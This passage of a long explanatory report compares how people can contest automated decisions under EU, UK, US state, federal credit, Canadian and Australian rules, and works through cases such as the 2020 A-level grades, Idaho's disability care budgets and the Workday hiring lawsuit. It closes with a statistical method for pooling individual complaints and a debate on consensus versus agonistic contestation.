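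The platform must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, which can mean modifying the system or no longer using it. *From gig to guarantee*, a guide by the law firm CMS, adds that the staff who oversee these systems need training and the authority to override them, and that platforms may not dismiss or discipline staff for doing so. The same protection could help loan officers who are afraid to depart from an automated score.

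Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Four met the deadline and 23 missed it, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (2026). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so, and Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) also lists Lithuania. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported that the Commission was urging governments to act swiftly.

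A directive doesn't by itself bind a private company, so a courier in France can't enforce these rights against a delivery app until France legislates. In the meantime, she can rely on the GDPR. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) warns that the directive leaves governments considerable leeway, so the details may differ between countries even after they legislate.

### The United Kingdom drops the prohibition

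Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone on almost any lawful basis. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

In return, the organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". This is a better test than whether an employee handled the file, but ministers can change its scope by regulation.

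The change is small for loans, because a British bank could already argue that automated decisions were necessary for its contracts. It matters more for an employer that wants software to reject most of 5,000 job applications. Under the old rule, the employer had to show that an exception applied, which was hard if people could have read the applications. Now it can use the software as long as rejected candidates have a way to complain. The new rule therefore relies more on individual challenges, although most people never make one.

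### California and Colorado

California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply to "significant decisions" about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business must give notice before it uses the technology. It must also either let people opt out or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools. People can also ask how the system used their information and what output it produced.

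The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that a decision falls outside the rules if a human reviewer understands the output, considers it along with other information and has authority to change the result. A bank could therefore avoid offering an appeal by having loan officers look at each file first, even if they nearly always follow the score. Many loan files are outside the rules anyway, because the state privacy law they implement exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which governs banks' customer data.

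Colorado's law applies more broadly than California's. It has no minimum company size, whereas California's rules cover only businesses with revenue above roughly $28 million or large-scale dealings in personal data (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado's law also covers insurance and public benefits, and it applies even if the software only "materially influences" a decision.

In May 2026 Colorado's governor signed a bill replacing the state's AI Act of 2024, which had never taken effect. The old act would have required organisations to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. The new law focuses on notices and individual rights, and a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could still delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

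Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an organisation has 30 days after a harmful decision to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. The person affected can correct inaccurate data, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". They can also ask for "meaningful human review", which the statute defines unusually well. The reviewer must be trained and have the power to change the result. They must also look at the underlying evidence, understand the main factors behind the software's output, and not accept that output by default.

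The organisation has to provide that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and this limit has become the main point of dispute over the state's implementing rules. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the draft published in August would require the reviewer, where feasible, to be independent of the original decision-maker and to work without the software's help. It would also presume that review is reasonable in some cases. SIFMA (2026), a financial industry association, asked the state to let businesses refuse review of high-volume decisions, such as credit card denials, if the notice states the criteria.

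The number of denials seems a weak reason to refuse review, because only people who ask would get one. A statement of the criteria also can't correct a record that includes someone else's missed payment.

The state had to adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the attorney general intended to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The legislature set aside $46,190 for this work in the first budget year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time position.

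### Credit notices and federal guidance

Americans who apply for credit have had stronger rights for decades, whether or not software made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving her completed application. It must give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't specific enough. But the official commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason even if she can't tell whether hers was too short.

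When a refusal relies on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to identify the agency that supplied it. The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute anything inaccurate. The agency then has 30 days to investigate, or 45 in some cases, and must delete what it can't verify. People can sue under both Acts, individually or as a class.

Federal guidance is less dependable. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they had to give specific reasons even if a model was too complex to explain. In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including one on algorithmic scores for workers. Lenders still have to give specific reasons, because the statute and the regulation require it. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate,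 to people harmed by the agencies' own "high-impact" AI.

### Canada and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and also covers systems that only assist an official. Before using a system, a department must assess its likely impact and publish the result. It must then give notice, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them. A human must make the final decision when a system has a high impact. The directive creates no new appeal body, and the government enforces it internally.

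In Australia, people can challenge many government decisions, automated or not, before the Administrative Review Tribunal, which opened after Robodebt. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they automate. This disclosure may help someone find out that software was involved, but it gives them no right to contest the decision.

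The table compares the main regimes.

| Law | Trigger | What a person can challenge | Who decides | Remedy | Can groups use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Software alone makes a significant decision | The decision | The organisation, then an authority or court | Human review, corrected data, sometimes compensation | Yes, through a non-profit |
| EU: Consumer Credit Directive | A credit assessment involves automated processing | The assessment and the refusal | The lender, then a dispute body or court | A second look, but no right to a loan | Yes, consumer bodies can sue |
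| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision relies on a high-risk system | Nothing directly | The organisation | An explanation | Yes, consumer bodies can sue |
| EU: Digital Services Act | A platform restricts content or an account | The restriction | The platform, then a settlement body or court | Restored content or account | Yes, a body can act for users |
| EU: Platform Work Directive | A system makes or supports a decision about a worker | The decision | The platform, then a court | Correction or compensation, and changes to the system | Yes, through representatives |
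| UK: Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision lacks meaningful human involvement | The decision | The organisation, then the regulator or a court | Human review | Yes, with people's authority |
| California | Software replaces human decision-making | The decision, unless the business offers an opt-out | The business | Human appeal or opt-out | No |
| Colorado | Software materially influences a decision | The data and the decision, but not the score | The organisation | Corrected data, and review if commercially reasonable | No |
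| US credit law | A lender refuses credit | The credit report, or discrimination | The credit agency or a court | Corrected report or damages | Yes, class actions |
| Canada: federal directive | A federal system makes or assists a decision | Whatever existing law allows | Existing reviewers | Depends on the programme | Depends on the programme |
| Australia: tribunal | A law makes a government decision reviewable | Facts, law and the use of policy | The tribunal | A new decision | Some organisations |

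### The refused loan in Europe and in Colorado

Suppose the applicant lives in an EU country that has put the Consumer Credit Directive into national law. The bank has to tell her that it refused the loan, that its assessment was automated and how she can contest it. She asks for an explanation and a copy of her data, which includes her former husband's missed payment. Under the GDPR she can have the record corrected, and whoever supplied it must normally pass the correction on to the bank. She then asks for a review. With the missed payment gone, her score rises from 0.73 to 0.82, and a reviewer who follows the bank's policy should approve her.

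If the missed payment really was hers, her challenge can go no further than the bank's review. The reviewer has to listen to her objection that 0.80 is too high, but can reply that the bank sets the cutoff. A data protection authority can order the bank to give a proper explanation or a real human review, but it has no general power to decide how much risk a bank should take. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to lend to her.

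Suppose the bank refuses her application in Colorado in January 2027. The federal notice lists her payment history as a reason and identifies the credit agency. She gets the report and disputes the missed payment, and the agency deletes it. Nothing in the federal dispute procedure then requires the bank to reopen her application. She can apply again, but the bank may have changed its model or cutoff by then.

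Colorado's law should help here because it lets her ask the bank for a human review and reconsideration. But the bank may answer that reviewing so many refusals is commercially unreasonable. If it does, she can't sue under the Act and can only hope that the attorney general acts. She also can't correct the score, and if she objects to the cutoff, she is no better off than the European applicant. She would have a stronger claim if she could show that the bank had discriminated, but her own file is unlikely to prove that.

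### Which laws reach beyond the individual case?

The Platform Work Directive's provisions go furthest, but most member states have not yet implemented them. A courier's successful complaint can oblige the platform to change its system, and platforms must evaluate their systems at least every two years with the involvement of workers' representatives. Settling with one worker would not end the duty to evaluate, whereas a settlement in Masterton's Robodebt case might have ended scrutiny of the scheme.

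The Digital Services Act addresses systemic problems separately from individual disputes. The largest platforms must assess each year whether their moderation endangers users' rights, reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. This is close to what Douek proposed. But when a user wins before a settlement body, only the disputed decision changes, and the Act doesn't require the platform to look for other users with the same problem.

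Data protection authorities in the EU can ban a form of processing, and under *SCHUFA* they can treat an unjustified automated decision as unlawful even if nobody has contested it. British regulators lost most of that power over automation itself when Parliament dropped the prohibition. The AI Act will require lenders to assess how their credit-scoring systems might affect people's fundamental rights, but not before December 2027.

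California requires businesses to assess the risks of using automated technology for significant decisions, and Canadian departments have to publish their impact assessments. Colorado's legislature removed the equivalent duty, but the state still requires records to be kept for three years. The attorney general could use them to detect a pattern across many refusals, if the office has enough staff to examine them. American credit law relies more on regulators and class actions, which can challenge a lender's rule when it discriminates or breaks another law.

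These rights mostly do not cover a lender's choice of a lawful cutoff. Regulators can make the bank assess, record or explain the cutoff, but the applicant has no right to make the bank justify 0.80 to anyone with the power to reject it.

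## How can people contest a whole system?

An applicant who can't make the bank justify its cutoff may do better by joining others who object to it. They could sue as a group, complain to a regulator, protest in public or take the story to a journalist. Such campaigns usually take longer than an appeal, but they let people challenge the rule itself, which someone reviewing a single refusal normally has to accept.

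### What happened in 43 disputes

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied how disputes over AI systems unfold. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "strike", and got 296 results. These results, news coverage and two earlier studies of 40 and 48 cases gave them 87 candidates. They kept only cases in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped at 43, when further cases added nothing new to their categories. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed a source, and resolved them by finding more evidence.

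All 43 disputes left a public trail, and many were famous. According to the study's table, organisations abandoned the contested system or project in 16 of them, but that is not a success rate, because a complaint that failed quietly would probably never have reached the database. Pi and colleagues also find that publicity helps challengers, but the selection weakens this conclusion because it left them hardly any unpublicised disputes to compare.

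Pi and colleagues sort the challengers into four kinds: affected individuals, public-interest groups, organised workers or professionals, and regulators. Individuals took part in 26 disputes but acted alone in only two. One won compensation from Air Canada, and the other, a McDonald's customer who objected to the company's collection of biometric data, got little or nothing. Regulators are usually the forum that others appeal to, but they count as challengers here because a regulator can also make demands it cannot enforce. For example, several European data protection authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, which has largely avoided paying because it has no offices or assets in Europe.

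The challengers targeted five things: a system's outputs, its design, the setting in which an organisation uses it, the organisation's own practices, and physical infrastructure such as data centres. Many began with one bad decision, then questioned how the organisation had bought or supervised the software. The organisations responded in six ways.

- *Denying responsibility:* Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had misled a customer about fares, was "a separate legal entity".
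- *Denying or playing down harm:* Arkansas officials pointed to disabled people whose home-care hours had increased, although nearly half had suffered substantial cuts.
- *Restricting challenges:* Clearview argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to a company based in New York.
- *Defending the algorithm:* Arkansas also called its software "much more objective" than human assessors.
- *Avoiding scrutiny:* a data centre developer in Missouri used confidentiality agreements to stop elected officials from telling residents about its plans.
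- *Conceding little, or late:* Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring warehouse workers and continued the monitoring in the meantime.

Pi and colleagues identify five factors that affected the outcomes. Challengers did better when they could trace a concrete harm to a particular organisation, when they formed coalitions that attracted attention, and when the organisation had a cheap alternative to the system. They also needed a body that could enforce a result and a way to present single incidents as part of a wider pattern. Strength in one factor didn't make up for the lack of another. Tracing the harm mattered most at the start, and enforcement after a win. These are the researchers' interpretations of 43 histories, so they are better treated as hypotheses than as measured effects.

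### A-level grades

British students won one of the fastest victories in the collection. In 2020 the government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most English university places, because of the pandemic. Teachers submitted a predicted grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then adjusted the grades with a statistical model that relied heavily on how each school's earlier pupils had done. If nobody at a school had recently got the top grade in physics, its best physics pupil in 2020 was unlikely to get one. Very small classes, which were more common in private schools, kept their teachers' grades.

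The model lowered nearly 40% of the grades, and state schools suffered most. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, called the system "robust" and "dependable". Students protested and threatened legal action. Four days after the results came out, the government dropped the algorithm and reinstated the teachers' grades. Senior officials resigned and parliament held an inquiry.

The students had several advantages that loan applicants lack. They all received their results on the same morning, so they could compare them and quickly see the pattern. One public body had produced the grades and had nobody else to blame. The government already had a complete set of alternative grades, although these were unusually generous and left some university courses with more qualified students than places. A bank sends its refusals on different days to people who have never met, and it has no second set of decisions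 ready.

### Idaho's care budgets

In 2011 Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities who lived at home or in the community. Some lost as much as 42%, according to the complaint in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the lawsuit that followed in 2012. An assessor recorded each person's needs on a form, and software converted the answers into dollars. For one woman, the software started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of where she lived, and made further adjustments to reach her budget. The department called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets", according to the web page *K.W. v. Armstrong* by the ACLU of Idaho, whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs.

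Sixteen people sued on behalf of about 3,600, and their lawyers found out how the department had built the software. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the department had started with the records of 3,512 people but could use only 733. One of the unusable records listed a person's budget as $24 million. The department's staff estimated that the software set inadequate budgets for 10% to 15% of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 people, but the department had never checked this estimate. Employees had previously reconsidered budgets by hand and raised 62% of those they looked at, but the department had since abolished that step.

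An ordinary appeal would have uncovered little of this. Hearing officers could not change a budget, and participants couldn't use the assessment booklet at a hearing because its publisher feared copying. Judge Lynn Winmill applied the *Mathews* test and decided that the risk of error outweighed the publisher's interest, particularly since the court could limit access to the relevant pages and forbid people to share them. Winmill also ruled that software this unreliable deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, and ordered the department to test it regularly and to find every participant someone competent to help with an appeal.

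The plaintiffs' original complaint, which Courthouse News excerpted, already alleged that the "secret budget setting methodology" violated due process. Pi and colleagues describe the plaintiffs as reframing their case around due process after trade secrecy had blocked them from examining the formula, which makes the change sound later than it was. The plaintiffs didn't need to know what was wrong with the formula to argue that nobody could challenge it. A due process claim can therefore avoid the Catch-22 of needing evidence to get evidence, but it isn't available against a private bank.

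The court approved a settlement in January 2017, and the department aimed to have new software within two years. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers helped it choose a different assessment. In 2021 the lawyers asked for the assessment's manual, but the association that owned the assessment refused to release it. Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) reports that a judge ordered a plan for disclosing the manual to people who appealed over how assessors had used it. The association then stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to start again.

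By then the department had missed a court deadline of June 2022. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Judge Winmill held it in contempt and made it pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring. Winmill thought the department had worked seriously on the problem but should have asked for more time instead of postponing the new system on its own. After thirteen years on the case, the judge also admitted that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise settlements meant to reform whole departments. ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) shows that the state was still choosing a replacement in September 2025.

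Pi and colleagues record the outcome as abandonment in progress. That label is generous, because the department was still using the old software in March 2025. The plaintiffs did make important gains in the meantime, as the court restored their earlier budgets and the settlement let them keep those budgets wherever they were higher than the software's figure. But a ruling about how a state calculates budgets doesn't stop its legislature from spending less. News From The States reports that Idaho has cut payments to care providers by $21.8 million, partly reversing 2022 increases that some lawmakers said were meant to support the new budget system.

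### Workday and the missing decision-maker

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and was rejected every time, according to *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias* (Lada, Neal and colleagues, 2025). In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplied software and that its customers decided whom to hire.

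In 2024 the court agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited anyone. But according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Workday could then be liable as the employers' "agent". Pi and colleagues write that the court "ultimately rejected" Workday's defence, but the court decided only that the claim could proceed.

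Suing the vendor, Workday, made a collective case possible. If Mobley had sued 100 employers separately, he would have had 100 small disputes, and no single employer's records would have shown what happened at the others. In May 2025 the judge allowed him to notify other applicants aged 40 or over because he had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's recommendations (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). Workday objected that its system had rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the period and that the notices might have to go to hundreds of millions of people, according to a filing cited by Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). Notifying that many people would be difficult, but the system's scale is also a good reason to examine it as a whole.

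A collective action of this kind includes only people who choose to join, and the deadline for joining was 7 March 2026. Anyone who never heard about the case, or never knew that an employer had used Workday, missed it. HR Dive reports that Workday also argues that the federal age discrimination statute doesn't protect job applicants from "disparate impact", meaning a neutral-looking rule that screens out one group more than others. If a court accepts that, statistics showing that the software rejected older applicants more often would not be enough to win the age claim. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let claims under California law proceed, without deciding whether the software discriminates. Workday had objected that the state's law didn't cover applicants outside California (People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed In Lawsuit Against Workday’s AI*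 (2026)).

### Turning complaints into evidence

Mobley had an unusual amount of evidence for one person because he had applied so many times. Most people have one refusal and can't tell whether it is part of a pattern. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a database where anyone who thinks a particular system has wronged them can file a report. An analyst then checks whether any group files more reports than expected for its size.

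Let μ⁰ be a group's share of all the people the system makes decisions about, and μ its share of the reports. The analyst chooses a multiple, β, and tests whether

μ > β × μ⁰

Reports arrive one at a time, and an analyst who looks again after each one has many chances to mistake a coincidence for a pattern. The test therefore requires a safety margin. In its simplest version, the analyst flags a group after t reports if the number that came from the group reaches

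t × β × μ⁰ + ½ √(2.07 × t × ln(k × (2 + log₂ t)² / α))

Here k is the number of groups under test, and α is the highest acceptable chance of ever flagging any group by mistake.

Suppose 20% of a bank's applicants live in one district but 40% of the reports come from there. The analyst is testing ten groups and accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm. She sets β at 1.5, so she tests whether the district's true share of reports is above 30%.

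| Reports so far | From the district | Needed to flag it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 52 |
| 400 | 160 | 164 |
| 600 | 240 | 235 |

The district's share is 40% in every row, but the analyst needs several hundred reports to be confident that its true share is above 30%.

The margin accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that people in the district are more willing to complain. If the 600 reports came from 60,000 applicants, and everyone who reported really had been wronged, two quite different banks could still have produced those reports.

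| | District | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 12,000 | 48,000 |
| Reports | 240 | 360 |
| Wrongful refusals if 25% of victims report everywhere | 960 (8%) | 1,440 (3%) |
| Wrongful refusals if 50% report in the district and 18.75% elsewhere | 480 (4%) | 1,920 (4%) |

In the third row, the bank wrongs people in the district far more often than other applicants, while in the last row it treats both groups alike. The reports are the same in both rows, and the analyst cannot tell from the database which row is true.

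Dai and colleagues deal with this by asking how large the difference in reporting would have to be to explain the group's overrepresentation. They compare the number of reports per wronged person in the group with the number in the whole population. If the group's ratio is at most b times the average, and the test has shown that the group is overrepresented by at least a factor of β, then the group is harmed at no less than β / b times the average rate. With β at 1.5 and b at 1.25, people in the district are wrongly refused at least 1.2 times as often as the average applicant. If b is 2 instead, the lower bound falls to 0.75, which is no evidence of extra harm. The analyst has to get b from another source, perhaps a survey.

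Reluctance to report can also hide harm. If a group suffers wrongful refusals at twice the average rate, but its members are half as likely to report them, it will send the number of reports expected for its size. The test would miss the harm, and such groups may include the people most in need of help.

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They entered the reports in date order, with β set to 2. One version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. The researchers already knew which side effect to look for, so this was easier than discovering an unknown problem.

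They also used records of 2019 mortgage applications at three large American lenders. They simulated the reports because no such database existed. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant's debts were low relative to income, and they tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. With β at 1.2, the same version of the test needed about 400 to 640 reports on average to flag a group, depending on who was most likely to complain. The first group it flagged had in fact suffered harmful refusals at about 1.7 times the average rate. A faster version did worse when the applicants with the weakest finances complained most. At one setting, the first group it flagged was on average only 5% worse off than the whole population.

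This seems enough to justify an investigation but not a verdict. An analyst also has to know who applied, which is public for American mortgages but not for most other decisions. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) discuss who might run such a scheme: the company that operates the system, an organisation that uses it, or an outsider such as a charity or government agency. They know of no public scheme for AI in mainstream use. People do complain on social media, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update about a week after users began posting its alarming replies. But few people would find a post about a refused loan interesting, and a fault that affects a few thousand applicants may never attract attention. Dai and colleagues also want the operator of a scheme to commit to acting on certain results, since otherwise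 it could collect complaints that nobody has to answer.

### Who can use each route?

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, distinguish a duty on an agency from a right that a person can invoke. The Sanskrit terms in the title come from the economist Amartya Sen, who used *niti* for rules and institutions and *nyaya* for what people get from them. The paper uses four questions to assess any policy: who is affected, what harm it tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct it. If a policy addresses only the first two, the government learns about its own systems, but the person affected has no way to seek a correction.

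Under North Carolina's policy, state agencies must notify people whom their AI may affect. The policy explicitly creates no enforceable right, so an agency that fails to give notice may have to answer to its superiors, but residents can't demand it. Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of the state's AI council and read 49 documents from 19 states. They warn that inventories and published plans may win public trust before anybody has a binding way to challenge a decision. They present this as a risk to test and have not yet shown that it happens.

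The main ways of contesting a whole system differ a good deal in who can set them in motion.

| Route | Who can start it | What it can achieve | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class or collective action | Affected people with a legal claim and a lawyer | Disclosure, compensation and a changed rule | Compliance after the ruling |
| Representative complaint | An organisation acting for others, if the law allows it | A regulator's investigation or order | A regulator willing to pursue it |
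| Public register of systems | The government, though anyone can read it | Knowledge that a system exists | Any way to object |
| Outside audit | Whoever commissions it or has access | Error rates across all decisions | Someone who must act on the findings |
| Impact assessment | The organisation itself | A record of expected harm before use | A public right to dispute it |
| Public record of appeals and rule changes | The reviewing body, though anyone can read it | Evidence of whether winning ever changes the rule | Power to order a change |

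Only the first two routes let people demand a response without the organisation's cooperation. Gaikwad and colleagues cite research on two of the others. According to one study, Canada's register of federal AI systems makes the systems visible but not contestable. Another found that New York City's bias audit rules for hiring software established that employers had followed a procedure, but left any remedy to other laws.

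The remaining routes are still useful because they produce information that plaintiffs need. Mobley could have used an independent audit of Workday's software, and Idaho's plaintiffs spent years obtaining facts that an honest impact assessment would have contained. A public record of appeals would have helped in the Robodebt case, where hundreds of people won their appeals but later applicants didn't find out.

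A legislature could make these duties useful to people by attaching rights that they can claim. For example, if a bank has to commission an audit, the law could entitle an applicant to a decision made without the score until the bank publishes the results. A regulator could likewise promise to investigate whenever reports about a lender passed the threshold in Dai and colleagues' test. Companies would object that competitors or activists could flood the database with reports, so the regulator would need to check a sample before acting.

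### Should people aim for agreement?

Many organisations prefer to involve people through consultations, design workshops and feedback forms. Pi and colleagues distinguish these methods from contestation because the methods depend on cooperation. Their supporters hope that people who listen to one another's reasons can settle on a rule everyone accepts. This ideal owes much to Habermas.

Chantal Mouffe, a theorist of democratic conflict, rejects that ideal. She argues that every agreement reflects the balance of power at the time and leaves somebody out, and that calling it a consensus makes it harder for the losers to object. She wants opponents to treat each other as adversaries who accept each other's right to fight for their position, not as enemies to be silenced. Writers call this approach "agonistic", from the Greek word for a contest. Applied to lending, it means that savers and borrowers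 disagree about the cutoff because they want different things, not because they have misunderstood each other, and a workshop won't change what they want.

Some evidence supports Mouffe's suspicion. Gaikwad and colleagues cite research finding that most attempts at participation in AI only inform or consult people. They also cite an older finding from urban planning that a consensus depends on who takes part. In Idaho, a cooperative working group compared three assessments, and apparently nobody in it asked whether the manual for the one they chose was secret. The problem emerged when the plaintiffs' lawyers demanded a copy.

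The Idaho case also shows the drawbacks of open conflict. After the plaintiffs won the argument about the manual, the manual's owner left, and the plaintiffs still had no new system. Winmill had written in 2016 that a revised budget tool agreed by both sides would be "far superior" to one imposed by the court, and the years since support that judgement. Open conflict also favours people who have the means to keep fighting. The Idaho plaintiffs had committed lawyers, and by 2016 the court had ordered the state to pay $400,234 of their fees. Most groups of refused borrowers have no comparable support.

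Agonistic writers explain persuasively why a dispute should stay open, but they say less about how to make decisions in the meantime. A bank has to use some cutoff tomorrow, and a disabled person needs a budget this year. The parties could adopt a rule for a fixed period and agree in advance on what would reopen it. For example, savers and borrowers might accept a cutoff of 0.80 for two years, but borrowers would be entitled to an earlier review if the bank changed its model or if one district's reports passed the threshold.
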